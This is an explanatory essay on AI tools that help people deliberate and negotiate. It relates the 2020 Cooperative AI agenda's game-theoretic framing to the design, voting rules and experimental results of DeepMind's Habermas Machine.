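# AI-mediated deliberation and negotiation among people, judged against the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda

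## What the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda hoped AI would do for human cooperation

In AI-mediated deliberation and negotiation, AI helps people reach agreements with one another. It may draft a statement for a divided group, map the opinions of a large public, coach someone before a hard conversation, speak for someone who is absent, or carry proposals between the two sides of a dispute. The AI may mediate between people or assist one of them, but the people remain the parties to the agreement.

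Most recent systems use language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, translate and answer questions. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples or human judgments, so that it does one job in a particular way. The human practices are much older. Deliberation is the exchange of views and reasons among people who must reach a collective judgment. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen by lot hear evidence on a public question, deliberate and make recommendations. In caucus mediation, the mediator hears each party privately, so a party can say things it would not tell the other side, and then proposes something all might accept.

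*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a research agenda for AI that would help people as well as machines to cooperate. When it appeared in December 2020, language models could do little of this work. Allan Dafoe was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and his seven co-authors, including Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, were at the AI company DeepMind. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million commitment, now funds research in the field. Dafoe and Graepel are trustees, and Hughes, Leibo and Larson advise it. The best-known later system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement, a short text meant to express what a group can jointly endorse.

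### Joint welfare and four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation as acting to improve the joint welfare of several parties. Agreement alone does not meet this definition, since a committee can vote unanimously for a sentence so bland that it changes nothing for anyone. Two firms that quarrel in public can still cooperate by sharing a pipeline that saves them both money.

The scope for cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests overlap. Cooperation is impossible when interests conflict completely, and when they coincide completely, whatever helps one party helps the others. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argues that most real situations involve either mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, or something closer to full agreement. In support, it notes that when two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, there are 144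 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet many of machine learning's best-known successes had come in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. By the paper's rough keyword count, around 10 to 15% of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

Preparing for the next pandemic, one of the agenda's own examples, requires all four of its capabilities. Governments need *understanding* of one another's beliefs, incentives and capabilities to agree on who pays for what, since the expected harm and the ability to pay vary between countries. They need *communication* because countries have to report outbreaks and believe one another's reports. They need *commitment*, meaning promises others can rely on even when breaking them would benefit the country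 that made them, because in a crisis governments come under great pressure to keep medical supplies at home. And they need *institutions*, which the agenda defines broadly, from unwritten customs to courts and treaty bodies.

### Two games

Dafoe and colleagues use small games to explain the capabilities, and most of the argument about what a tool for agreement can and cannot do is based on two of them.

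In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers, Row and Column, choose between problem C and problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row chooses, but would like Row to work on it too. Row is content with either problem as long as they work together. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

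Suppose Row believes that Column will choose C with probability *p*. Choosing C is then worth *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), or 1.1*p* − 0.1, to Row, and choosing D is worth 1 − *p*. C is the better choice when *p* exceeds 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. If Row knows nothing about Column's preferences and sets *p* at one half, Row expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, and so chooses D. Column chooses C. Row gets nothing and Column gets 0.5, although each could have had 1. This happens because Row doesn't know what Column prefers, not because either is selfish or dishonest. Once Row learns Column's preference, *p* rises to nearly 1 and Row chooses C too.

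The Prisoner's Dilemma looks similar on the page.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Here cooperating is worth 1.5*p* − 0.5 to Row and defecting is worth 1.5*p*, so defecting is better by half a point for every value of *p*. This is true even if Row knows Column's preferences, plans and character perfectly. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and both get 0.

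A conditional commitment can change the outcome. If Column can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Row does, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Repetition can also support cooperation. Against a partner who will never cooperate again after one betrayal, defecting brings 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperating brings 1 in every round, so cooperating is at least as good as long as the chance of a further round is at least one in three. The 2020 agenda counts both the linking of one game to others and the expectations that develop through repeated play as institutions.

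How much communication helps depends on the players' incentives. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each fears being the only one to turn up. Saying "stag" is enough to solve this, because a hunter whose partner believes the announcement does best by keeping to it. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who hears "I am going straight" may benefit from pretending not to have heard.

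In the assurance game, an accurate summary of Column's wishes is enough to solve the problem, because Column has no reason to misstate them and Row will act on the summary without any promise or penalty. An AI that writes good summaries can therefore bring about cooperation, in the full sense of the definition, wherever people's ignorance of each other is the main obstacle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an equally accurate summary would change nothing. So when a group agrees after reading an AI's text, it matters which game the group was in.

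### One party's adviser or everyone's mediator

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish two perspectives on such problems. Researchers who take the individual perspective try to help one party achieve its goals in a cooperative setting, usually by making that party better at understanding, communicating or committing. Those who take the planner perspective try to improve some notion of welfare for the whole population, using policies, norms, mediators and other things that shape everyone's behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues observe that work from the individual perspective tends to focus on machine agents, though it could equally focus on machine aids to humans, while work from the planner perspective more often concerns populations of people.

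A coach that prepares one spouse for a divorce negotiation belongs to the individual perspective, and a mediator between the spouses belongs to the planner's. The coach may win its client a larger share of the house without making the couple jointly better off, and may even leave them worse off if the other spouse responds in kind. According to the 2020 agenda, a fully competent cooperator needs something of both perspectives, including the ability to see the problem as the whole group would. But the Cooperative AI Foundation guesses in *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of its introductory course, that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that negotiates good deals for them than one that always puts the common good first.

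The agenda takes the parties' fundamental preferences as given, and leaves the problem of aligning a machine's goals with its owner's intentions to the separate field of AI alignment. But deliberation often changes what people want, or at least what they say they want. Much of the time, what changes seems to be a belief about how to satisfy a fundamental preference, such as a view on the level of a carbon tax, rather than the preference itself. If a conversation does change someone's deeper values, it is unclear whether to judge the result by the old values or the new, and the agenda's definition of joint welfare does not settle the question.

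### Tools for people rather than machines

Much of the agenda is about how artificial agents might learn conventions, model each other's beliefs or invent a language. Its proposals for helping humans cooperate with each other are scattered throughout. There are quite a few, and most are fairly different from a chatbot that drafts consensus statements.

To improve understanding, Dafoe and colleagues suggest trusted AI advisers that could help people learn together about the consequences of their actions. They also discuss ways a machine could infer a person's preferences, for instance from choices between pairs of options. They mainly have machine agents in mind, but a mediator would also need to infer preferences, and they warn that this is hard even when the person is willing to help. People cannot fully state their preferences about large questions and may not be conscious of them. When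 interests conflict, people also have reason to misstate their preferences.

The agenda covers communication in the most depth. Communication depends on common ground, the information and positions that all members of a group accept and know the others accept. The agenda tends to use the term for shared information, such as a vocabulary or picture of the world, so its main example of AI that helps humans find common ground is machine translation. Speech-to-text and text-to-speech systems come next, then machines that can teach. Later builders of consensus tools have mostly used the term to mean shared positions, which are harder to find.

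When people's interests partly conflict, translation is not enough, because they may lie to each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposes that AI could serve as a trustworthy mediator and help design procedures in which honesty is each person's best policy, which economists call incentive compatibility. Cryptography could let people share information for one narrow purpose and otherwise keep it private, so that medical researchers could analyse many patients' health data without being able to see it. Automated negotiation systems could search through possible deals and revise an offer until it suits both sides better.

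The tools for commitment are less conversational. They include platforms where people build reputations they would be sorry to lose, formal languages for writing contracts, and "smart contracts", programs that carry out a bargain when its conditions are met. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a human example of the kind of commitment these tools are meant to support. American states that join it promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states do the same, so no state risks acting alone.

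"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" proposes that AI help with institutions such as voting rules, auctions, the fair division of goods and the pricing of congested roads. Its boldest idea is that people would decide what an institution ought to achieve and leave an AI to design it. It cites Polis, an online platform for public consultation, as an early example of a system that takes account of opinions people express in their own words, where theories of voting usually allow only rankings or scores. The paper also describes a drawback. A learned procedure may perform better than a simple vote but be much harder to explain, and part of the public's attachment to democratic procedures may come from their simplicity and transparency. This worry still applies, because people who lose a show of hands can check the result by counting, which is harder to do with a learned procedure.

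The agenda mentions the mediator, the item on the list closest to the Habermas Machine, only in passing. That need not count against it, since the models that made such a machine practical came later. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since covered the newer tools in another course unit, *AI for Human Cooperation*, where students compare Polis with the Habermas Machine and can watch a talk on the latter by Christopher Summerfield, whom Dafoe and colleagues thanked for his comments in 2020. Human cooperation is still only one part of the field. In 2026 the Foundation and its partners issued a call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, for research on AI agents that different owners deploy in the same digital spaces. In July of that year the Foundation co-hosted a workshop in Seoul on how AI could strengthen democratic decision-making, which it describes in *Supercooperation* (2026).

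### When better cooperation does harm

Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to how their programme could go wrong. The most obvious risk is that people who cooperate may harm others by doing so. Bidders at an auction can collude on price, and criminals can use reputation systems on hidden markets to trust one another. A tool that helps a residents' group agree raises the same problem if the residents agree to keep a hostel out of their street.

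The skills that help people cooperate can also help them coerce each other. Knowing what someone wants and fears helps a negotiator make an acceptable offer, but it also helps a blackmailer. Someone who can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. Coercion cannot simply be removed, because cooperation often depends on some of it. People trust contracts, for example, partly because a court will penalise whoever breaks them. More understanding can also make people less cooperative. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites experiments in which people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly, perhaps because those with more time noticed that they could keep the money.

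Despite these dangers, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" hypothesizes that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to make people better off overall. Its first theoretical argument is that the primary effect of cooperation is, by definition, to benefit those who cooperate, while any harm to outsiders is secondary. Its second is that when everyone gets better at coercion the gains tend to cancel, much as two chess players who both train hard stay roughly level, whereas gains in cooperation add up. The paper also points to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

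The cancelling argument depends on AI capabilities being "widely shared", so it fails when a landlord has a capable AI negotiator and the tenant has none. The historical argument describes which structures survived, not how their members fared. The agenda concedes that the cancelling argument depends on the social context, and it leaves open when the benefits outweigh the harms. As safer tools, it suggests contracts that need everyone's consent, which may favour cooperation more than a power to bind oneself alone, and communication channels that either side can ignore, which give a bully little leverage.

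### Telling cooperative intelligence from a good summary

Dafoe and colleagues use the phrase "cooperative intelligence" in the 2020 agenda without formally defining it. They describe a human capacity that grew from solving a few kinds of problem to solving many, from personal quarrels to arms races. The Cooperative AI Foundation defines it as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and adds that researchers have yet to work out exactly what those skills are. In the 2024 forum post *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, a member of the foundation's staff prefers a tighter definition: an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. These descriptions share the idea that cooperative intelligence is the ability to find and bring about arrangements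 that leave several parties better off, including when their interests partly conflict.

In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), including Leibo, tested AI agents in simulated social situations such as haggling and collective action by workers. In some tests, copies of the agent made up most of the group; in others, it was a newcomer among strangers. The agents came from a 2024 contest. Contestants supplied only the code around a language model, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model, and the organisers judged entries on situations they had not shown to contestants. Some agents did moderately well at negotiation, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Because of their age, these agents are poor evidence about present ones.

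Smith and colleagues built every situation so that an agent could do well only by taking up opportunities for mutual gain, and they decided beforehand which strategies counted as cooperative. The score could then be the share of players who cooperated, without weighing one player's welfare against another's. In a real dispute, such as one over immigration, nobody has settled beforehand which answer is the cooperative one.

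In *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation tells grant applicants that AI tools serving people must directly address the mixed motives in the problem. It gives text summarization and most chatbots as examples of work it will generally not fund. This requirement is sensible but hard for outsiders to apply, since a mediator's proposal and a skilful summary can be the same paragraph. They differ in how the system arrived at the text and what happens afterwards. Neither the agenda nor the Foundation gives a test for this, but four questions follow fairly naturally from the capabilities and the two games.

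1. **Does the system predict what each party would accept?** A summary restates what people have already written. A mediator has to judge how each of them will take a sentence they have not yet seen. The proper evidence is a forecast for each person, checked against that person's actual response. A high average rating is weaker evidence, because people may simply like clear and courteous prose.

2. **Does it find joint gains the parties would have missed?** Joint gains are the extra value parties create together, for example by each giving way on what matters less to them. Suppose one neighbour cares mostly about noise at night and the other mostly about a parking space. A faithful summary lists two positions on noise and two on parking. A good mediator proposes quiet after ten in return for the space. To know that the neighbours would have missed this, one has to see what they, or a human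 mediator, manage without the machine. The Foundation likewise encourages applicants to compare their results with a human baseline.

3. **Does it still work when people gain by misleading it?** Suppose five people name their preferred budgets as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, and the system proposes the average, 38. The last person can claim to want 200 and drag the proposal up to 60. Had the system taken the middle value, 30, the exaggeration would have achieved nothing, and this is why Dafoe and colleagues mention median rules among the mechanisms that can reward honesty. Prose is harder to protect than a number. Anyone who guesses that a drafting system gives ground to strong feeling has a reason to feign it, and an experiment in which participants have nothing riding on the result cannot show how the system would cope.

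4. **Does the agreement affect what people later do?** Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could sincerely endorse a statement that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. It is true, and each would still do better by defecting. Ratings that people give at the end of a session cannot detect this. One has to go back later and find out whether they paid, complied or voted as they had agreed to, and whether they would have done so anyway.

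A tool can fail on some of these questions and still be useful. One that passes only the first may be all people need when they want compatible things but do not know it, like Row and Column in the assurance game. The last two questions matter most when someone could gain by lying or breaking a promise.

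## How the Habermas Machine writes and chooses a group statement

The Habermas Machine grew out of an earlier system at DeepMind. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues wanted a language model to write a statement that a particular group would accept. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to please a typical user, which makes little sense when users disagree, for example about whether to renationalise the railways.

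The team recruited 3,211 people in Britain, sorted them into 746 small groups and asked them to write short opinions on political questions. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), drafted 16 statements from a group's opinions. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system combined these predictions into a welfare score for each draft and showed the group the draft with the highest score.

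### Adding up agreement

To turn several predictions into one figure, Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions from economics. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted agreement scores of the *n* members, the group's welfare is

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how heavily inequality counts against a draft. With α at 0, *W* is the plain average, which economists call utilitarian. The formula has no value at α = 1, so there the *n*th root of the product of all the scores takes its place, and this is the Bernoulli-Nash function. As α grows without limit, *W* approaches the lowest score in the group. That version is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for the worst-off.

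Suppose a group of five has two drafts to choose from.

| | Predicted scores | Utilitarian | Bernoulli-Nash | Rawlsian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft X** | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 1 |
| **Draft Y** | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The utilitarian function picks X, which delights four people and appals the fifth. The other two pick Y.

In practice the choice of function made no reliable difference. When Bakker and colleagues had groups rate statements chosen under each of the three, no function's statements scored best on the measure that function was meant to maximize. In the only comparison that stood out, the least satisfied members rated the utilitarian statements higher than the Rawlsian ones, the opposite of what the Rawlsian function was meant to achieve. The team suspects that the utilitarian function was already raising the lowest ratings, so all three had similar effects. The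 predictions may also have been too rough to identify drafts that the functions would rank differently.

For all three functions, the team assumed "for simplicity" that the scores measure strength of preference and that one person's 5 means the same as another's. The training gives this little support, because the second model learned only to predict which of two statements a given person would prefer. If we add ten to all of one person's scores, those predictions stay the same, but that person will probably never count as the least satisfied. The Rawlsian choice may therefore change, while the utilitarian choice stays the same because every draft gains equally. However, people whose scores are widely spread have more influence on the utilitarian average, and in a model trained this way a wide spread means that someone's choices are easy to predict, which is not the same as caring a lot.

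The 2024 system uses rankings instead, probably for this reason. A ranking records only that a person prefers one draft to another, so nobody has to compare one person's 5 with another's. Rankings also let the same rule count both predicted preferences and real votes. But they don't show how strongly people feel, so someone who finds a draft slightly clumsy and someone who finds it intolerable may both put it last.

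People who used the 2022 system preferred its statements to those of an untuned Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. On 41% of the questions that had divided a group, at least one statement won everyone's agreement, though sometimes only mild agreement. People also preferred the system's best statement to the best of their fellow members' opinions about 65% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because members wrote those opinions to express only their own views.

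A better test was to leave out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. The people left out agreed with the statements about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, than the people included, though both groups thought the statements were about equally well written. So the statements did depend on whose opinions were used, and their appeal did not come only from good writing, though a faithful summary of the opinions would pass this test too.

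### One question, from opinions to final vote

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The design follows caucus mediation, and group members never talk to one another. The members know that an algorithm writes the statements.

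A group usually has five members and discusses three questions in about an hour. For each question, the procedure is as follows.

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average is 65 words, and most people give reasons as well as a position.
2. A generative model, again a fine-tuned Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, takes in the question and all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
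3. A personalized reward model takes the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and produces a score for how much that member is likely to agree. Five members and 16 candidates make 80 scores, which the system turns into five predicted rankings.
4. A social choice rule, meaning a procedure that turns several people's rankings into one collective choice, picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The rule is the Schulze method. The system repeats the drafting and the simulated election until it has several winners, normally four.
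5. The members read these statements, rate them and rank them. The Schulze method picks a winner again, this time from real rankings.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement. The generative model takes in the critiques along with the original opinions and the winning statement, and the system drafts and selects a new set.
7. The members rank the revised statements. Finally, they choose between the winner of the first vote and the winner of the second.

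Voting therefore takes place at two levels, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. Each of the four statements shown to members is the best of 16 drafts, so members see only four of the 64. Their own vote can correct the reward model's mistakes only among those four. If the model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, that person may never see the drafts they would have liked best.

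*habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, goes through a session on compulsory voting from the paper's supplement. The first winning statement said that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly opposed it. It also suggested that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, an idea none of the participants had brought up. The statements revised after the critiques differed from the first winning statement only in small details. In the end, four of the five participants opposed fines for not voting, and one still disagreed.

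The suggestion about turnout goes beyond summary by adding an option that might appeal to both sides. It is also a fairly easy compromise, because no one in the group had to give anything up. A single session is not enough to tell how often the machine produces such ideas.

### How people's answers trained the two models

The training data came from 2,473 people, in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. The generative model learned to write group statements from these people's quality ratings, and the reward model learned from their rankings to predict what each person would prefer.

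According to *habermas machine*, the team kept the generative model's statements that people had given an average quality rating above 5 out of 7, and fine-tuned the model to produce similar statements from the same opinions. New participants then rated the improved model's output, and the team ran this cycle three times. Bakker and colleagues had used much the same method in 2022. They said they filtered by quality and ignored agreement so that the drafts would still express a variety of stances for the selection step to choose from. They also shuffled the order of the opinions so that the model would not learn to favour whichever came first.

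The reward model is much smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters. Its lessons came from people who had each ranked four statements. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and for each pair the model had to predict which statement the person had put higher. It used a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers statement *i* to statement *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

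P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))

If two statements have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring statement's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. Because the model takes in the person's own opinion, it can predict that the same sentence about taxes will please one member and annoy another.

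The reward model was also trained to predict whether people had rated a statement as good quality, so some of its skill may lie in recognising drafts that nearly everyone likes. Bakker and colleagues had a similar worry that people may call a statement well written when they mean that they agree with it, and that confident writers may then have more influence on the result. They tried to remove another kind of noise by asking participants to rate every statement twice, and found that about a third gave answers too inconsistent to use.

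The supplement to the 2024 paper also compares the reward model with a much larger general model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to *habermas machine*, Gemini, working from instructions alone, predicted people's rankings better than chance but clearly worse than the small specialised model. Language models have improved so much since Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024 that the comparison is poor evidence about whether a mediator still needs its own reward model.

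### An election among near-copies

Sixteen drafts written from the same five opinions will often be much alike, and some voting rules work badly when options are similar. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) gives a real example from 1969, when voters chose a name for a Canadian city about to be formed by a merger. Opinion polls showed that most voters preferred "The Lakehead" to "Thunder Bay", but the ballot offered "Thunder Bay", "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead". "Thunder Bay" won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for "Lakehead" and 8,377 for "The Lakehead". Schulze notes that the problem is worst in referendums, because anyone can write many almost identical proposals; a language model can write them in seconds.

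The same problem can occur in a group of five. Statements A, A′ and A″ all propose lowering the voting age to 16, in slightly different words, while statement B proposes keeping it unchanged.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1** | A | A′ | A″ | B |
| **Person 2** | A′ | A | A″ | B |
| **Person 3** | A″ | A | A′ | B |
| **Persons 4 and 5** | B | A | A′ | A″ |

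If only first choices count, B wins with two votes, while each copy of A gets one. But three of the five people prefer any copy of A to B. If the model had written A only once, A would have beaten B by 3 to 2, so the group's decision would depend on how many copies of A the model wrote.

Repetition can also help a proposal. Suppose the split goes the other way, with two people ranking the statements A, A′, A″, B and three ranking them B, A, A′, A″. Between A and B alone, B wins by 3 to 2. But if a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none, A gets 12 points and B only nine. The copies put B three places below A on its opponents' lists, while B's supporters still rank A second.

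Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if replacing an option with a set of clones never changes the winner, except that one of the clones wins if the original option would have. In both examples, A, A′ and A″ are clones, and neither first-choice voting nor the points system is independent of clones.

The Schulze method starts by comparing every pair of options. In the table above, A beats B by 3 to 2 and beats each of its copies by 4 to 1. The method always elects an option that beats every other option head to head, so A wins. A would also win without the copies.

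Sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose seven people vote on A, B and A′, again a looser variant of A. Three rank them B, A′, A; two rank them A′, A, B; and two rank them A, B, A′. Then B beats A′ by 5 to 2, A′ beats A by 5 to 2, and A beats B by 4 to 3, so each option loses to one of the others.

The Schulze method deals with this by comparing chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, which in this example is the one with the fewest voters behind it. A has a direct victory over B with four voters behind it. B has a chain to A through A′, and each victory in that chain has five voters behind it, so B finishes ahead of A. B also finishes ahead of A′ by five to four, so B wins.

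This example also shows that independence of clones does not cover near-copies. Without A′, A would have beaten B by 4 to 3. Adding A′ made B win, because two people ranked B between A and A′, which were therefore not strict clones. Chooi and colleagues call the property "brittle" for this reason. They cite *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (Pierczyński and Szufa, 2024), which includes an election in which near-clones change the Schulze result. A language model's drafts are more often near-copies than exact copies, and people may care about small differences in wording. The Schulze method probably still handles near-copies much better than first-choice voting does, but there is no guarantee that they won't change the winner.

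There are other reasons to choose the Schulze method. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* lists it and Ranked Pairs as the only well-established rules that are both independent of clones and monotone (a winner cannot lose because someone moves it up in their ranking). More than 200 organisations use it, by Schulze's count. *habermas machine* adds that it is robust to strategic voting, but this protects only the vote, and people can still exaggerate in their written opinions.

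### Should the number of copies count?

Chooi and colleagues' deeper objection is that independence of clones may be undesirable. A model might write 99 neutral statements that people see as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. A rule that is independent of clones treats this as a choice between two options, so the insulting statement wins if a bare majority prefers it.

They instead propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives each group of voters blocking power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In the example, the people insulted prefer 99% of the alternatives to the insult, so they could block it if they made up more than 1% of the voters.

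Copies count in this approach because a statement's share of the drafts measures how mainstream it is, and the neutral statements win partly because there are so many of them. This gives the generative model a lot of power. If it leans towards one side, it will produce more drafts of that kind, and the opposing side will be less likely to have enough preferred alternatives to block them. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is fair only if the mix of drafts is broadly acceptable to the voters. The Schulze method is less exposed to a lopsided set of drafts, but it lets a bare majority decide the outcome. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average, but this does not protect the minority in any particular group.

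In tests that Chooi and colleagues ran with voters simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable coalition would have wanted to block. It is unclear how often this would happen with real groups.

### What the machine leaves undone

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine does not check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. If participants' opinions are ill-informed or harmful, the group statement may be too. The team reduced this risk by vetting the questions in advance and leaving out those likely to provoke offensive comments. For real use, they recommend placing the system inside a larger process with a balanced selection of participants.

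The machine also doesn't question the participants. A human mediator in a private meeting can ask why someone opposes a tax on sugary drinks, and may learn that the person would accept it if the money went to school meals. The Habermas Machine has only what people thought to write in a few sentences. The critique gives them a second chance to explain themselves, but they have to guess what information would help.

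The machine also handles one question at a time. A group may discuss the retirement age in one round and free childcare in the next, and some members might give way on the first to get what they want on the second. The machine cannot propose such a deal, because each round starts afresh and produces its own statement. It would also lack the necessary information, since a ranking of four statements about the retirement age does not show how much anyone cares about childcare.

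## What changed when people used it

Despite these gaps, people tended to prefer the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups that used it ended up somewhat less divided. Tessler and colleagues gathered the evidence in the UK between January and August 2023, and preregistered their sample sizes and main analyses. Their total of 5,734 participants appears to include the people who helped train the two models. About half that number took part in the tests.

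### The contest with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people and formed 75 groups, each meant to have six members. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator. The others wrote opinions on four questions, one at a time, and for each question compared a statement from the machine with one from the mediator.

The mediators were therefore ordinary participants, not professionals. The team trained them to write effective group statements and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Everyone earned more than the living wage, and the bonuses could raise a mediator's pay by up to about half. The explainer *habermas machine* mistakenly calls these mediators "untrained".

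Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and groups estimated this rate at 57.5%, plus or minus about four points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to luck. Participants also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated their quality higher. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

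The machine's lead over amateur mediators was modest, and that comparison had no critique round. In the main experiments, which did include critiques, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial winner 64 to 68% of the time, depending on the cohort. This margin is wider than the machine's lead over the mediators and, although the comparisons differ, it suggests that a second attempt may matter more than whether a person or a machine writes the statement. Professional mediators would normally make several attempts.

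*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper from the same team, describes human mediators as "competitive with the AI" in groups of up to five. It predicts that AI's main advantage will be in much larger groups, because no person could read and combine a thousand opinions in an afternoon. The 2024 experiments didn't test this, since no group had more than five people giving opinions. The later paper also warns that a system seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements.

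People may have preferred the machine's statements partly because of what they believed about it. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a research lab's summary of a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, describes their concern that participants saw the AI as objective and judged its work accordingly. They argue that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. One could test this by showing the same statement to some people as a machine's work and to others as a person's. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the 12-point lead came from the wording.

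### How far the groups converged

People can prefer a statement without changing their minds. To see whether participants had changed their minds, Tessler and colleagues asked them to rate their agreement with a fixed position, such as "Taxes are too high", before the first discussion and again after the last. From these ratings they calculated group agreement, the percentage-point gap between those who agree with a position and those who disagree. The score is 60 whether 80% agree and 20% disagree or the reverse, because only the size of the gap counts.

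A group of five can score as follows.

| Larger side | Smaller side | Neutral | Group agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the three main cohorts, 1,692 people in 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds of deliberation. Group agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third, or about eight points on average. If a group is split 3 to 2 and one person joins the majority, the group's score rises from 20 to 60. The average rise would be eight points if this happened in one group out of five and nobody changed sides in the other four.

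In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two cohorts showed similar increases. The net gain equaled about a fifth of the groups that were not unanimous at the start. More than 60% of groups still had at least one member who was neutral or on the other side.

The group agreement score is based on how many people are on each side, not on how strongly they feel. It can therefore make a lukewarm group look united, since five people who each "somewhat agree" score 100, the same as five who strongly agree. It can also miss real changes of mind, since a group that goes from 3–2 in favour to 3–2 against scores 20 both times.

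The increase does not seem to come just from learning what others think, because group agreement did not rise in a separate cohort whose members rated one another's opinions without a mediator. It is less clear that the mediator has to be a machine. In an exploratory analysis of the contest, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. They suggest that caucus mediation may bring people together whoever mediates. *habermas machine* likewise reports, from the paper's supplement, that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did.

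One weakness of that analysis is that participants read both statements in every round, so the machine's statement may have changed their views even when they preferred the human's. A cleaner test would give some groups only a human mediator and others only the machine. Until someone runs that test, the machine's small advantage in writing statements is not evidence that it is better at reducing disagreement.

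### What people said about their own views

After each round, participants answered a short survey about whether their view had changed. They said it had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases, had not changed in 60.3%, and had moved in some other way in 4.6%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did.

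More than 60% of the answers came from people who said their view was unchanged. Even if all the other answers favoured the group statement, at least a quarter of the total must have come from people who said their view was unchanged and still thought the group statement expressed it better. They had only five minutes to write their own opinion, so the machine may have worded it better or added a qualification they were happy to accept.

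The people who endorsed the final statement most strongly also moved most towards the starting positions of the rest of their group. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement allows people to shift. The causation could also run the other way, because someone already coming round to the group's view will tend to like a statement of it.

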